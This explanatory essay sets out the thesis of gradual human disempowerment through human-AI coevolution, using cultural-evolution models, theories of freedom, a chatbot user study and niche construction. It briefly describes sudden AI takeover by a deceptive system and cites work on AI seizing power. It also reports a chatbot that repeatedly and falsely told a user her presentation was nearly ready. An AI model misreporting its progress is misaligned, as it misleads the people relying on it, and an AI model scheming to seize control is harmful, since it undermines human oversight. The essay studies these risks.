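# Human and AI coevolution as a pathway to gradual disempowerment

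## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence takes over people's roles. It might come about through coevolution, in which two populations each change what succeeds in the other. People adapt to AI systems, developers adapt the systems to the people who use and pay for them, and the habits that succeed may leave people with less influence. Nobody has measured this in a whole society.

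In this invented example, each step is sensible for whoever takes it. Twelve planners in a city office decide who may build extensions, shops and blocks of flats. One starts drafting decisions with an AI system, which cuts the time for each draft from two days to an afternoon, and her colleagues do the same. The office now answers applicants in two weeks instead of ten, and the council soon writes a two-week deadline into its rules. Trainees used to learn the job by writing the simple decisions, but the AI system writes those now, so the office hires fewer trainees and then none. Fifteen years later, the planners who learned to work unaided have retired. By law a human planner still decides every case, and the planners can still reject a draft. But none of them can check one without asking another AI system, and if they went back to drafting by hand, they would miss the deadline on most cases.

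### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the general claim for whole societies. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to look after people even without that deliberate influence. For example, a government funded by taxes needs its citizens to be productive and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than deliberate influence to keep institutions serving human interests, and that it is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

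Oil states are the closest thing to a real case. A government that gets its revenue from oil and barely taxes its citizens has less need to listen to them. The comparison is only partial, because even the harshest oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI could in principle replace.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems come to do most of the work, firms and governments will no longer depend on people. Those that keep people in every role will lose ground to rivals that do not. Because money buys political influence and politics shapes culture, a loss of human influence in one area will spread to the others. Eventually, people will be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, because keeping humans alive takes land, energy and materials that could be put to other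 uses.

This differs from the better-known story of a sudden AI takeover, in which a very capable system, or several acting together, deceives its developers and seizes control. Gradual disempowerment requires no jump in capability and no hostile or scheming AI, and it can happen even if each system does exactly what its operator asks. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that humans could lose control of the future even if researchers solved the "alignment problem" of making AI systems faithfully pursue their operators' goals. The two scenarios therefore call for different defences, since tests that catch a deceptive model would not detect the problem in the planning office.

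Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed this process and tried to stop it, the usual remedies would shift the burden elsewhere. For instance, if the state supports everyone whose job has gone, citizens depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them. This explains why resistance would be hard, but it does not establish that resistance would fail, and Kulveit and colleagues say that intervention is still possible.

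### How habits evolve

The coevolution version of the claim draws on the study of cultural evolution, meaning change over time in socially learned traits such as skills, norms and routines. Like Darwinian evolution, it requires variation (people do things in different ways), transmission (they learn from one another) and selection (some ways of doing things pass to more learners than others). It doesn't require genetic change or deaths, because a habit spreads if more people take it up than drop it. *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* lists stone tools, urban legends, the sound holes of violins and aeroplane landing gear as examples. Culture can also change much faster than genes because people learn from their peers as well as their parents, so a drafting habit can spread through an office in a week.

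When people copy each other at random, habits become more or less common by chance. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* notes that the result can resemble natural selection when people instead copy those who appear to do better, which is called payoff-biased copying. *Cultural linkage* gives a simple formula for this, in which the probability of copying someone is that person's payoff divided by the total payoff of everyone available to copy. Suppose a planner watches three colleagues. Two close ten cases a month, and the third, who uses AI, closes twenty. The planner copies the AI user with probability 20/40, or one half, compared with one third under random copying. Over many months and many planners, AI use can spread through the office even if its advantage is modest.

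The theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson defined a conformist as someone who is more likely to adopt the majority behaviour than a person who copies someone at random, a definition that *Conformity in mate choice* repeats. If 70% of an office uses AI, a newcomer who copies a random colleague has a 70% chance of taking it up, and a conformist has a higher chance. While AI users are still a small minority, a conformist is less likely to take it up than a random copier. So a new habit has to spread through its payoffs at first, and conformity can entrench it once most people have adopted it.

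Real people imitate others less than the formulas imply. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews laboratory work and reports that some participants do not conform at all and that people conform less than would maximise their payoffs. *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* reports that in experiments where people can copy, invent or carry on as before, they most often carry on as before. A model in which everyone keeps comparing payoffs and switching may therefore overstate how fast behaviour changes.

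A habit can spread without anyone wanting its eventual effects. It can look better in every comparison people actually make and still leave everyone worse off. In the *Cultural linkage* model, people see how successful someone is overall but not which habit produced that success, so they sometimes copy a habit that makes them worse off. For example, a planner may be quick because she has both an AI system and twenty years of experience, but a newcomer can copy only her use of the AI system. The harms also appear later than the benefits. The faster draft arrives on the first day, while the loss of unaided skill (how well a person performs when the tool is taken away) develops over months, and the shortage of trained successors over a decade or more. Much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the choice, such as a resident in fifteen years' time who needs someone to explain a refusal.

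Historically, customs that badly damaged the communities practising them tended to vanish when those communities failed. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as a rough safeguard against harmful customs. They argue that it held because only people carried culture, and that it weakens once AI systems can also create and pass on culture.

### Two stable states, and the difficulty of going back

A harmful habit is more worrying when it is harder to drop than to take up. This can happen when a change reinforces itself, as it does on a bus line that loses riders. When few people ride, the operator cuts service to save money. Waits get longer, more riders give up, and the operator cuts again. The cycle can also run the other way, with more riders paying for more buses, which attract more riders.

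*A model of the vicious cycle of a bus line* (Bar-Yosef, Martens and Benenson, 2012) puts this into equations, using surveys of how long passengers will wait. In one survey, only 10% would wait more than 15 minutes. The model assumes that a bus is most profitable with 50 passengers. With 1,250 potential riders, a fifth of whom have no other way to travel, the line can settle into either a few buses carrying only the people with no alternative or frequent buses carrying most of the 1,250. There is a tipping point between these two states, and the line shrinks if it has fewer buses than that and grows if it has more. With only 500 potential riders, the line always shrinks until it carries only those with no alternative.

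This situation is called bistability: the same conditions allow two stable outcomes, and which one a population reaches depends on its history. One town could have a full bus line while an otherwise identical town has a nearly empty one. A budget cut that pushed the number of buses below the tipping point could also empty a busy line for good, even if the money later came back.

A related property is hysteresis, in which an effect persists until conditions have moved back well past the point where it first appeared. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example. In its model, workers choose between unaided and AI-assisted work and tend to copy colleagues who earn more. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. An expert's unaided work is worth 1. As the basic benefit of AI slowly rises, most people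 keep working unaided until it reaches about 0.925, when the population switches to AI. If the benefit then falls, people return to unaided work only once it has dropped to about 0.325, because their own skill has faded and their unaided work is worth less. These thresholds depend on parameter values chosen for illustration, and nobody has estimated them for a real workforce.

### The argument in five premises

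Put together, these ideas yield an argument with five premises.

1. Reliance on AI pays the individual and spreads by copying. Reliance means the share of a task, or of people, for which the work is handed to the tool. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, gives everyday cases: a software developer, a student or an analyst watches how the tools serve their peers before taking them up. The premise fails wherever AI-assisted work earns less than unaided work. That can happen late as well as early, because of crowding, the fall in value of AI-assisted work as more people produce similar work.

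2. Reliance changes the skills, norms and institutions that later people inherit. In the planning office, the inheritance is a two-week deadline and no trainees. (Biologists call the general process, in which organisms alter the environment that then acts on them and their successors, niche construction.) The change can even begin before an AI system is able to do the job. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. If each person's loss of skill ended with that person, and newcomers still learned the work properly, this premise would be false.

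3. The changed conditions reward more reliance. As unaided skill falls, unaided work pays worse, and AI becomes the better choice even if it has not improved. But there are forces pulling the other way. In the simplest version of the Frigerio model, two stable states appear only if the effect of lost skill is clearly stronger than crowding. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), another theoretical model, has a single feedback loop that can end in improvement, balance or decline, depending on how dependent on AI people are.

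4. The losses include the means by which people keep a say. This is the step from dependence to disempowerment, and it needs its own evidence. Plenty of adults have forgotten long division, and it has not cost them their vote. What matters is whether people lose the ability to judge what a system does, to refuse it, or to run things some other way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep both the legal authority and the physical access to switch a system off, and still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, adds a possible intermediate stage: teams of humans and AI assistants outcompete humans working alone, while the values expressed in the teams' work drift away from those of people working without AI.

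5. Nothing reverses the process in time. A claim that nothing will intervene is hard to support, since it has to rule out law, public anger, professional pride and ordinary prudence. An office can keep some experts in practice, maintain an independent fallback and rehearse the switch to it. The case for the premise is hysteresis. In Lambiotte's model, losing skill leaves the threshold for taking up AI where it was but makes the return harder, and a temporary spell of low prices can leave people relying on AI after prices have gone back up. Whether the population returns depends on how fast people can relearn.

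The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all five together a chance of about 33%. That is not the total risk of gradual disempowerment, because there are other routes to it. The original argument of Kulveit and colleagues does not require anyone's skills to fade. If AI systems became better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, institutions could stop needing people even if people kept all their skills.

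### Who advances the thesis

The worry predates the term "gradual disempowerment". Kulveit and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 of a future in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's core values. They also cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described a slow catastrophe driven by how well machine learning achieves whatever is easy to measure, and Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who in 2023 described companies automating in response to one another until their trade no longer depended on human welfare. Eisenpress (2024) used nearly the same phrase in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

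The paper by Kulveit and colleagues appeared in January 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version that year in its *Position* category, for papers that argue for a view. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours then took up the idea in *Gradual disempowerment*, which presents it as a danger that would remain even if nobody ever built a scheming AI. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), groups the paper with similar accounts by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and others, and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

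The subject reached a general audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. A day later, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* noted that the 2025 paper describes a scenario without giving a probability or timetable. Duvenaud has since told Wiblin that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. Others have begun to treat the outcome as settled. In *Handing over humanity*, a November essay, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected humanity to be permanently disempowered under a benevolent AI. He thought this much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die.

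## Agency, dependence and loss of power

The fourth premise moves from lost skill to lost power, a step that some writers pass over quickly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets out a chain in which handing decisions to AI weakens people's abilities, which then makes it impossible for them to contest those decisions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses one word, "enfeeblement", for the erosion of both capabilities and agency. If losing capabilities always meant losing agency, every study showing that AI users lose skill would also be evidence of disempowerment.

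Four things can change when a planner starts using AI. The first is her skill at drafting without it. The second is her dependence, meaning how much worse off she would be if the help stopped. Dependence differs from reliance. Someone who uses a calculator for every sum relies on it completely, but would lose only a few minutes a day without it. The third is her individual agency, which includes forming her own view of what a good decision looks like and acting on it. The fourth is the collective influence that planners, councillors and residents have over the office, such as some ability to get the two-week deadline changed.

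Loss of skill and loss of power can occur separately. A planner who has forgotten how to draft, but who visits each site and rejects inaccurate drafts, has lost a skill and little else. If the council buys a system that issues decisions automatically, even the best drafter in the office loses her say in them, although she is as skilled as before.

### Five cases of dependence

Most people in cities have almost no ability to grow food without help, and they depend so entirely on others for it that they would soon go hungry if deliveries stopped. They still have plenty of power over what they eat, because they can choose between shops, farmers need their money, and they vote for the governments that inspect food.

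A carmaker that buys a vital part from the only company able to make it can lose power without losing any skill. Its engineers may understand the part perfectly, but the supplier can double the price and the carmaker has to pay. The carmaker is much safer if it buys most of what the supplier produces, because then neither can do without the other.

A minister can legally overrule her civil servants, but she will seldom find grounds to do so if everything she knows about a subject comes from their briefings. She needs another source of information, such as an outside economist or a hostile newspaper, and the planners in the invented office have none.

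Someone with a pacemaker may die if it stops. She cannot check its settings, cannot sensibly refuse it and will probably never recover the ability it replaces. But it lets her climb stairs and go to work, so it would be odd to say it has disempowered her.

The easiest case seems to be a person who gladly hands her tax return to an accountant and could do it herself next year. She has lost nothing that matters to her. *Who's in Charge?* likewise treats deference to AI as not in itself a sign of disempowerment and not necessarily a problem. Her ability to stop is what matters here, because being glad proves little. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a prisoner who comes to want whatever the warden wants has not become free, which IEET's *Freedom* calls the adaptation argument. If the accountant's client lost the option of stopping, she might not notice, since she would feel the same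 about the arrangement as before.

### When dependence becomes disempowerment

The cases suggest five questions to ask about people who depend on a system or its supplier.

1. Can they judge the result by some means that the supplier doesn't control?
2. Can they refuse it at a cost they could bear?
3. Can they switch to another provider?
4. Can they recover the ability, and soon enough for it to help?
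5. Does the other side still need them?

| | Judge | Refuse | Switch | Recover | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City dweller buying food | Mostly | Any one seller | Yes | Not alone, but farmers have the skill | Yes, as a customer |
| Carmaker with one supplier | Yes | Only at great cost | No | Perhaps, over years | Depends on its share of the supplier's sales |
| Minister and civil servants | Only with outside sources | Yes, in law | Slowly | Partly | Yes, for authority and budgets |
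| Pacemaker patient | Through a cardiologist | Hardly | With surgery | Probably not | Barely |
| Client of an accountant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a customer |
| Planning office after fifteen years | Only with another AI system | One case at a time | Between AI suppliers | Over many years | Mainly for a signature |

Some of these answers are debatable, and all of them are matters of degree. The planning office does badly even though it has kept its legal powers. Its planners can change supplier, but a new system trained on much the same data as the old one may make the same mistakes, and so be a poor check on it.

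*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies a similar test to whole societies. It argues that delegation does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems they rely on, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The danger is that these safeguards stop giving people a realistic way to regain control.

The pacemaker patient does badly on nearly all of the five questions, but she is protected because other people can judge and refuse for her, and they answer to her or to someone on her side. Her cardiologist owes her a duty of care, a regulator can order a recall, and she can sue the manufacturer. So a person can safely lose an ability if others keep it and she can hold them to account. That protection depends on most of those others not being in her position. If regulators, doctors and judges all needed the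 manufacturer's own software to tell whether a pacemaker was working, nobody could check it independently.

### Freedom as non-domination

Accountability is central to one of the main modern theories of freedom. Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, defined one party as dominating another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other could make. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere tomorrow and nobody would stop him. Pettit compares freedom to a row of open doors with no doorkeeper who could shut one with little or no penalty. He later called this idea freedom as non-domination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes it as independence from arbitrary power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition of domination and applies it to algorithms.

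This explains the pacemaker case well, since the manufacturer can interfere with the patient's life but not with impunity. It also explains why some restrictions leave people free. In another of Pettit's examples, an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the drinks cupboard. And it gives a reason to worry about an AI supplier that has behaved perfectly so far, if it could change the product tomorrow and customers would have to accept it.

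But domination normally requires someone who dominates, and in the planning office nobody took control from anyone. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated government could reduce domination, since algorithms have no will of their own and leave less room for an official's discretion, mood or bias. Sparks and Jayaram make this conditional on citizens having equal influence over whoever runs the algorithms. But people in a society that formally met this condition could still lose the knowledge needed to change course.

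*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates power over other people from the power to do things, and names three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power, incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, but its distinctions also fit slower processes. Evidence about fading skills bears mostly on incapacitation, and usually a mild form of it, while the thesis of gradual disempowerment is mostly about disenfranchisement. Premise 4 has to connect the two, and a study that measures only how well people perform without AI cannot establish that connection.

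Theories of autonomy raise a problem that the five questions mostly do not cover. Hamilton contrasts Pettit's view with what Isaiah Berlin called positive liberty, the wish to be one's own master, which includes governing one's own desires. A person might be able to refuse, switch and relearn, and still want only what years of conversation with an AI system had led her to want. Relatedly, Bales mentions that AI systems could shape civilisation indirectly by shaping people's beliefs and preferences. Being able to judge a result gives a person some protection, but not if she got her standard for judging it from the AI system too.

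Pettit's definition of domination does not include the fifth question, whether the other side still needs you. His closest concept is antipower, a reciprocal power over whoever governs your life. Being needed gives people some of this power even where the law gives them none, as when workers strike. It is also the only protection on the list that people cannot restore just by practising, because it depends on what the alternatives to them can do. Bales points out that AI systems far more capable than people would gain little from controlling human labour, so they would have less reason to seize power over people, but also one less reason to avoid harming them.

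### The case that delegation enlarges agency

The best argument against premise 4 is that people gave up self-sufficiency over many generations, and most of them can do far more as a result. A surgeon who grew her own food and made her own clothes would have little time left for surgery. One person can also gain power to do things without another losing it. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, while patients gain years to pursue their own plans.

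*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, extends this argument to government. It argues that because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, handing decisions to AI that reliably served their interests could increase their "effective control" over what happens, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. This is a fair objection to counting every delegated decision as a loss, since a bad driver has more control over where she ends up if she takes a taxi.

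For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users (18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin) from April to July 2025. Participants first recorded short videos about three notable experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed each participant for about two hours at home or at work. In each country, they also interviewed four participants jointly with a friend or relative. They later spoke to 12 participants again.

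People most often reported a stronger sense of agency. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating complex institutions. Some of the gains would help with the first of the five questions. A parent in Singapore, for example, used AI to learn about autism services and felt better able to judge whether clinicians knew their job.

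Errors did little to deter people who felt these gains. One business owner asked a chatbot to make an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the presentation was nearly ready, but ten hours before the meeting she still had nothing. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. The failure mattered less to her than the help she had already received, including help leaving a religious cult.

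Participants reported the fewest gains in dealing with institutions, and most of those were personal, such as tailoring a job application. They generally did not feel more able to influence the labour market, the government or the technology itself. A German actor and support worker described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. By their own account, then, participants' individual agency rose while their collective influence stayed flat or fell, as one would expect from premise 4. The same pattern would also be unsurprising if AI had no effect on politics, since help with personal tasks such as writing emails is unlikely to change a government.

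The study cannot establish whether the gains were real. It records what people felt, has no comparison group, and recruited daily users, so it leaves out people who tried a chatbot and gave up. Google funded it and employs several of its authors. Some participants suspected that they were losing abilities even as they felt more capable, including one who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains. This could mean that AI helps these people most, that people with the fewest alternatives become the most dependent on it, or both. Not everyone felt a gain. For example, a young man in Singapore who used AI only to look things up felt as much in control of his life as he had before.

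The appeal to specialisation also has a gap. Specialists gave up many skills but kept some that other people needed, so surgeons depended on farmers for food and farmers depended on surgeons for treatment. An AI system that could do both jobs would leave them all dependent on whoever controlled it, with much less to offer in return. History is therefore good evidence that people can lose most of their skills and still gain power, but weaker evidence about what happens when they have few skills left that anyone needs.

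### Growing richer with less influence

People can become richer while losing influence if the economy grows but their share of its spending falls. Suppose people control all the spending in an economy worth 100. Thirty years later the economy is worth 3,000. People control 300 of it, and AI-run firms that answer to no human owner control the rest. People are three times as rich on average, but their share of spending has fallen from 100% to 10%.

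Their extra money buys much more of anything that factories can make in larger quantities. It helps them less when they compete for land, electricity or a politician's attention, because their rivals now have nine times as much to spend. If land prices rose thirtyfold along with the economy, each person could afford only a tenth as much land as before.

Relative disempowerment is this fall in people's share of influence, which can happen while their lives improve. Absolute disempowerment is a fall in what people can do or obtain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that humanity could lose its influence permanently and remain prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an absolute version, and *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that they compare the people in it to cattle on an industrial farm. The land example shows how a relative loss could become absolute if other bidders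 price people out of something they need to live.

The example depends on firms that answer to no human owner, and critics see no reason to expect such firms. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and that if AI does earn wages, governments can tax them. It adds that competition doesn't force anyone to give property to AI, since an owner can tell AI systems to make as much money as possible and still keep the profits. Wiblin put much the same objection to Duvenaud, who welcomes protections of this kind but doubts that ownership is enough. Duvenaud cites the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. They are a good example of relative decline, though they lost out to other people, and many of them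 stayed rich.

The critical post predicts instead that a few owners, executives and officials will hold most of the power. By its rough guess, everyone losing power while AI reliably serves human interests is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will be disempowered, but most people could lose their influence in either case. The remedy would differ, however, because people who still have votes can tax owners or break up their companies.

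Other critics ask why people would accept a gradual loss of power. One reader of Kulveit and colleagues wondered how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician winning votes by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. The paper *Why do we need social singularity?* similarly argues that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and treat people as onlookers. As examples of resistance, it cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers, who went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. It adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. The Luddites are a mixed precedent, because the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

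In a LessWrong discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a co-author of the thesis answered a related objection by arguing that people might still fail to act together even if everyone had a faithful AI representative. States in an arms race could each send a brilliant AI diplomat, and the diplomats might race to make binding threats instead of reaching a settlement. The co-author was not certain of this, and said the main question was whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* tries to make the best case for the thesis with a scenario in which hundreds of decision-makers adopt ideologies that deny anything is being lost, and countries cannot verify one another's AI systems. The scenario was more convincing than expected, but still seemed unlikely.

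The objection about starving voters works best against absolute disempowerment, which would give everyone an urgent reason to resist. People who are three times as rich have less reason to resist. Most participants in the study by Beacock and colleagues were very sceptical about AI's effect on society but did not plan to change how they used it.

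## Niche construction: how people change the conditions they adapt to

Premise 2 is that reliance on AI changes the skills, norms and institutions that later people inherit. Biologists have studied the general process, niche construction, since the 1980s, mostly in other animals. Earthworms, for example, had ancestors that lived in water, and they still have the kidneys of a freshwater animal, which ought to be a handicap on land. They manage because they tunnel, secrete mucus and drag dead leaves underground, which changes the soil enough to solve the problem. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), in *Niche Construction*, point out that a species can come to fit its environment by changing itself or by changing the environment, and earthworms mostly changed the environment. The planners in the planning office did the same when they rearranged the office until they hardly needed to draft,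 instead of learning to draft faster.

Niche construction is the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. A niche here means all the selection pressures on a population, or everything around it that affects which traits succeed.

The idea goes back to the Harvard geneticist Richard Lewontin, who objected to the picture of an environment that sets fixed problems for organisms to solve. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, put it that "the environment and the organism actively codetermine each other". Lewontin also wrote this as equations. If O is the state of the organisms and E the state of the environment, the conventional picture is

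dO/dt = f(O, E)  and  dE/dt = g(E)

Lewontin revised a model of evolution in which organisms change in response to their environment but do not affect it. In that model, the environment changes only through other causes, such as the weather. He replaced its equation for environmental change with dE/dt = g(O, E), in which the environment's rate of change depends on both the organisms (O) and the environment (E).

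Every organism changes its surroundings a little, so the definition of niche construction needs a threshold. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, give three tests. The first is that the organism significantly changes its conditions, and the second is that the change affects which traits succeed in some population, either its own or another. Passing these two is enough for niche construction. Evolution by niche construction must also pass the third, which is that a population has changed as a result. A planner who uses AI to write one letter passes none of the tests. If her office stops hiring trainees, it passes the first. It passes the second if newcomers who draft by hand now find it harder to get or keep a job, and the third if hand drafting becomes rarer for that reason. Even in biology, nobody has yet shown that the third test is met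 for many of the nests and burrows that textbooks use as examples.

A change must also last long enough to matter. Organisms can keep renewing it, as spiders do when they rebuild their short-lived webs, or it can outlast them, as improved soil outlasts the worms that worked it. Biologists call the second case ecological inheritance, in which one generation passes an altered environment to the next. Odling-Smee and colleagues compare it to inheriting property. Nothing has to be copied, the heirs need not be relatives, and they can receive it at any age. Similarly, a planner may have to meet a two-week deadline that exists because of people they never met.

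### A worked example

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001), in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, modelled a population in which a learned behaviour builds up some resource, R, and R then affects which genes do well. R runs from 0 to 1 and changes each generation like this:

R(t) = k₁R(t−1) + k₂x(t) + k₃

Here x is the share of the population with the behaviour, k₁ is the fraction of the resource that carries over from the previous generation, k₂ is how much the behaviour adds, and k₃ is what arrives from elsewhere. The three constants add up to 1. (A second version covers behaviour that uses the resource up.)

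Selection between two variants of a gene, A and a, depends on R. If nothing else affects survival, and the effect of the resource has a strength of 0.3, someone with two copies of A has a fitness of 1 + 0.3R and someone with two copies of a has a fitness of 1 + 0.3(1 − R). So A does better than a when R is above 0.5 and worse when R is below 0.5.

Suppose k₁ is 0.9, k₂ is 0.08 and k₃ is 0.02. If nobody has the behaviour, R settles at 0.2. Now suppose everyone takes up the behaviour for twenty generations and then drops it.

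| Generation | Who has the behaviour | R | Variant that does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 0.20 | a |
| 1 | Everyone | 0.28 | a |
| 4 | Everyone | 0.48 | a |
| 5 | Everyone | 0.53 | A |
| 20 | Everyone | 0.90 | A |
| 21 | Nobody | 0.83 | A |
| 25 | Nobody | 0.61 | A |
| 29 | Nobody | 0.47 | a |

In generation 3, everyone performs the behaviour, but there is no sign yet that it has changed the direction of selection. By generation 25, selection favours A even though nobody has performed the behaviour for five generations. The genes respond later still. *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, an earlier paper by Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, calls the slow start "inertia" and the late finish "momentum".

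Nearly all of this delay comes from k₁. With k₁ at 0.5, k₂ at 0.4 and k₃ at 0.1, R has the same limits of 0.2 and 1, but selection switches to A in the first generation and switches back in the second generation after the behaviour stops. The equation also gives generations less weight the older they are. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* presents a more recent model that makes the same assumption, but notes that the earliest generations might have the most weight. That seems more realistic for things like technical standards, where the first choice constrains all the later ones.

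The 2001 paper also describes how A can be lost for good. If the behaviour spreads slowly, A can fall below one copy in ten million before conditions begin to favour it, and in a small population it may have vanished by then. Likewise, an office might discover how valuable hand drafting was only after the last person who could do it had left. That loss would be less final than the loss of a gene, since people can relearn a skill from books or from another office.

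Harmful traits can also spread through a whole population. In one of the paper's cases, people with the healthier of two habits have a fitness of 1.1 and everyone else has 0.9. But when parents differ, only a quarter of their children pick up the healthier habit. While the unhealthy habit is rare, copying multiplies the number of people who have it by about 1.5 each generation, and worse survival multiplies it by about 0.82 relative to everyone else. The habit therefore grows by about 23% a generation at first, and eventually everyone has it. This spread is due to biased copying and does not depend on R. Laland, Matthews and Feldman describe another route that does depend on the altered environment. A behaviour that lowers fitness can spread if it creates conditions that favour a second trait and the same individuals tend to have both.

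These results show what could happen for some values of the constants. With other values, the behaviour makes the population more stable or hardly affects it.

### Milk and the gene for digesting it

Dairying is the best-studied human case. Lactase is the enzyme that digests lactose, the sugar in milk, and most people, like other mammals, stop making it in childhood. Some people keep making it all their lives, a trait called lactase persistence. The main genetic variant responsible for it in Europe is recent.

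In the usual account, farmers began to keep animals for milk, people who could digest it got more food and had more surviving children, and as they became more common their communities relied on milk even more. The dates fit the first part of this account, since dairying began thousands of years before the gene variant that lets adults digest milk became common. The ages at which people slaughtered sheep and goats suggest dairying in south-west Asia in the ninth millennium BC, and pots from north-west Anatolia contain milk fat from the seventh. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) note in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that the variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the variant did not become at all common until about 2000 BC. It had probably reached its present level in western central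 Europe by about AD 1200, according to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)*, which found lactase persistence in 72% of a medieval German sample, compared with 71–80% in Germany and Austria today.

The second part of the account has not held up as well. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) combined about 7,000 fat residues from pots at more than 550 sites with DNA from nearly 1,800 prehistoric people. If milk drinking drove the change, the variant should have spread fastest where and when people used the most milk, but milk use explained the spread no better than assuming that selection had been the same everywhere since farming began.

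Two other measures explained the DNA data much better. The data were 689 times more probable if selection followed population fluctuations, a stand-in for famine, than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density, a stand-in for infectious disease. The study's explanation is that milk gives diarrhoea to some adults who lack lactase, which is unpleasant for a healthy person but can kill someone who is starving or already ill. Modern data fit this. Among some 333,000 people in a British health database, 92% of those without the variant mainly drank cows' milk, compared with 93% of those with it, and the variant made almost no difference to how long people lived or how many children they had. However, famine and disease are hard to observe directly in prehistory, and the same method gave some support to an older theory about sunlight and calcium.

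This is still niche construction, since the gene would have been useless without milk. But more of a practice does not necessarily mean more selection. People drank milk for millennia with little visible effect on their genes, and much of the selection may have come in bad years. If AI is similar, an office could lose its ability to work without it and not notice for years, until the service failed. That would not necessarily strengthen the case for disempowerment, because frequent failures would favour offices that had kept people in practice. A reliable AI service might therefore do more lasting damage to skill than an unreliable one.

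### A new process or a new name?

Biologists disagree about how much niche construction theory adds. Kevin Laland, a leading advocate, wrote *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland et al., 2014) with four sceptics. They all agreed that niche construction happens, and that biologists could in principle study it without the theory.

The sceptics use the term "evolutionary process" only for something that directly changes how common gene variants are, and they recognise four: natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration. In their view, dairying altered the environment and natural selection then changed how common the variants were, much as it would have after a change in the climate. They argue that calling niche construction a process confuses a cause of selection with selection itself. They also object that the definition of niche construction covers everything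 an organism does, and ask for a prediction that ordinary theory could not explain.

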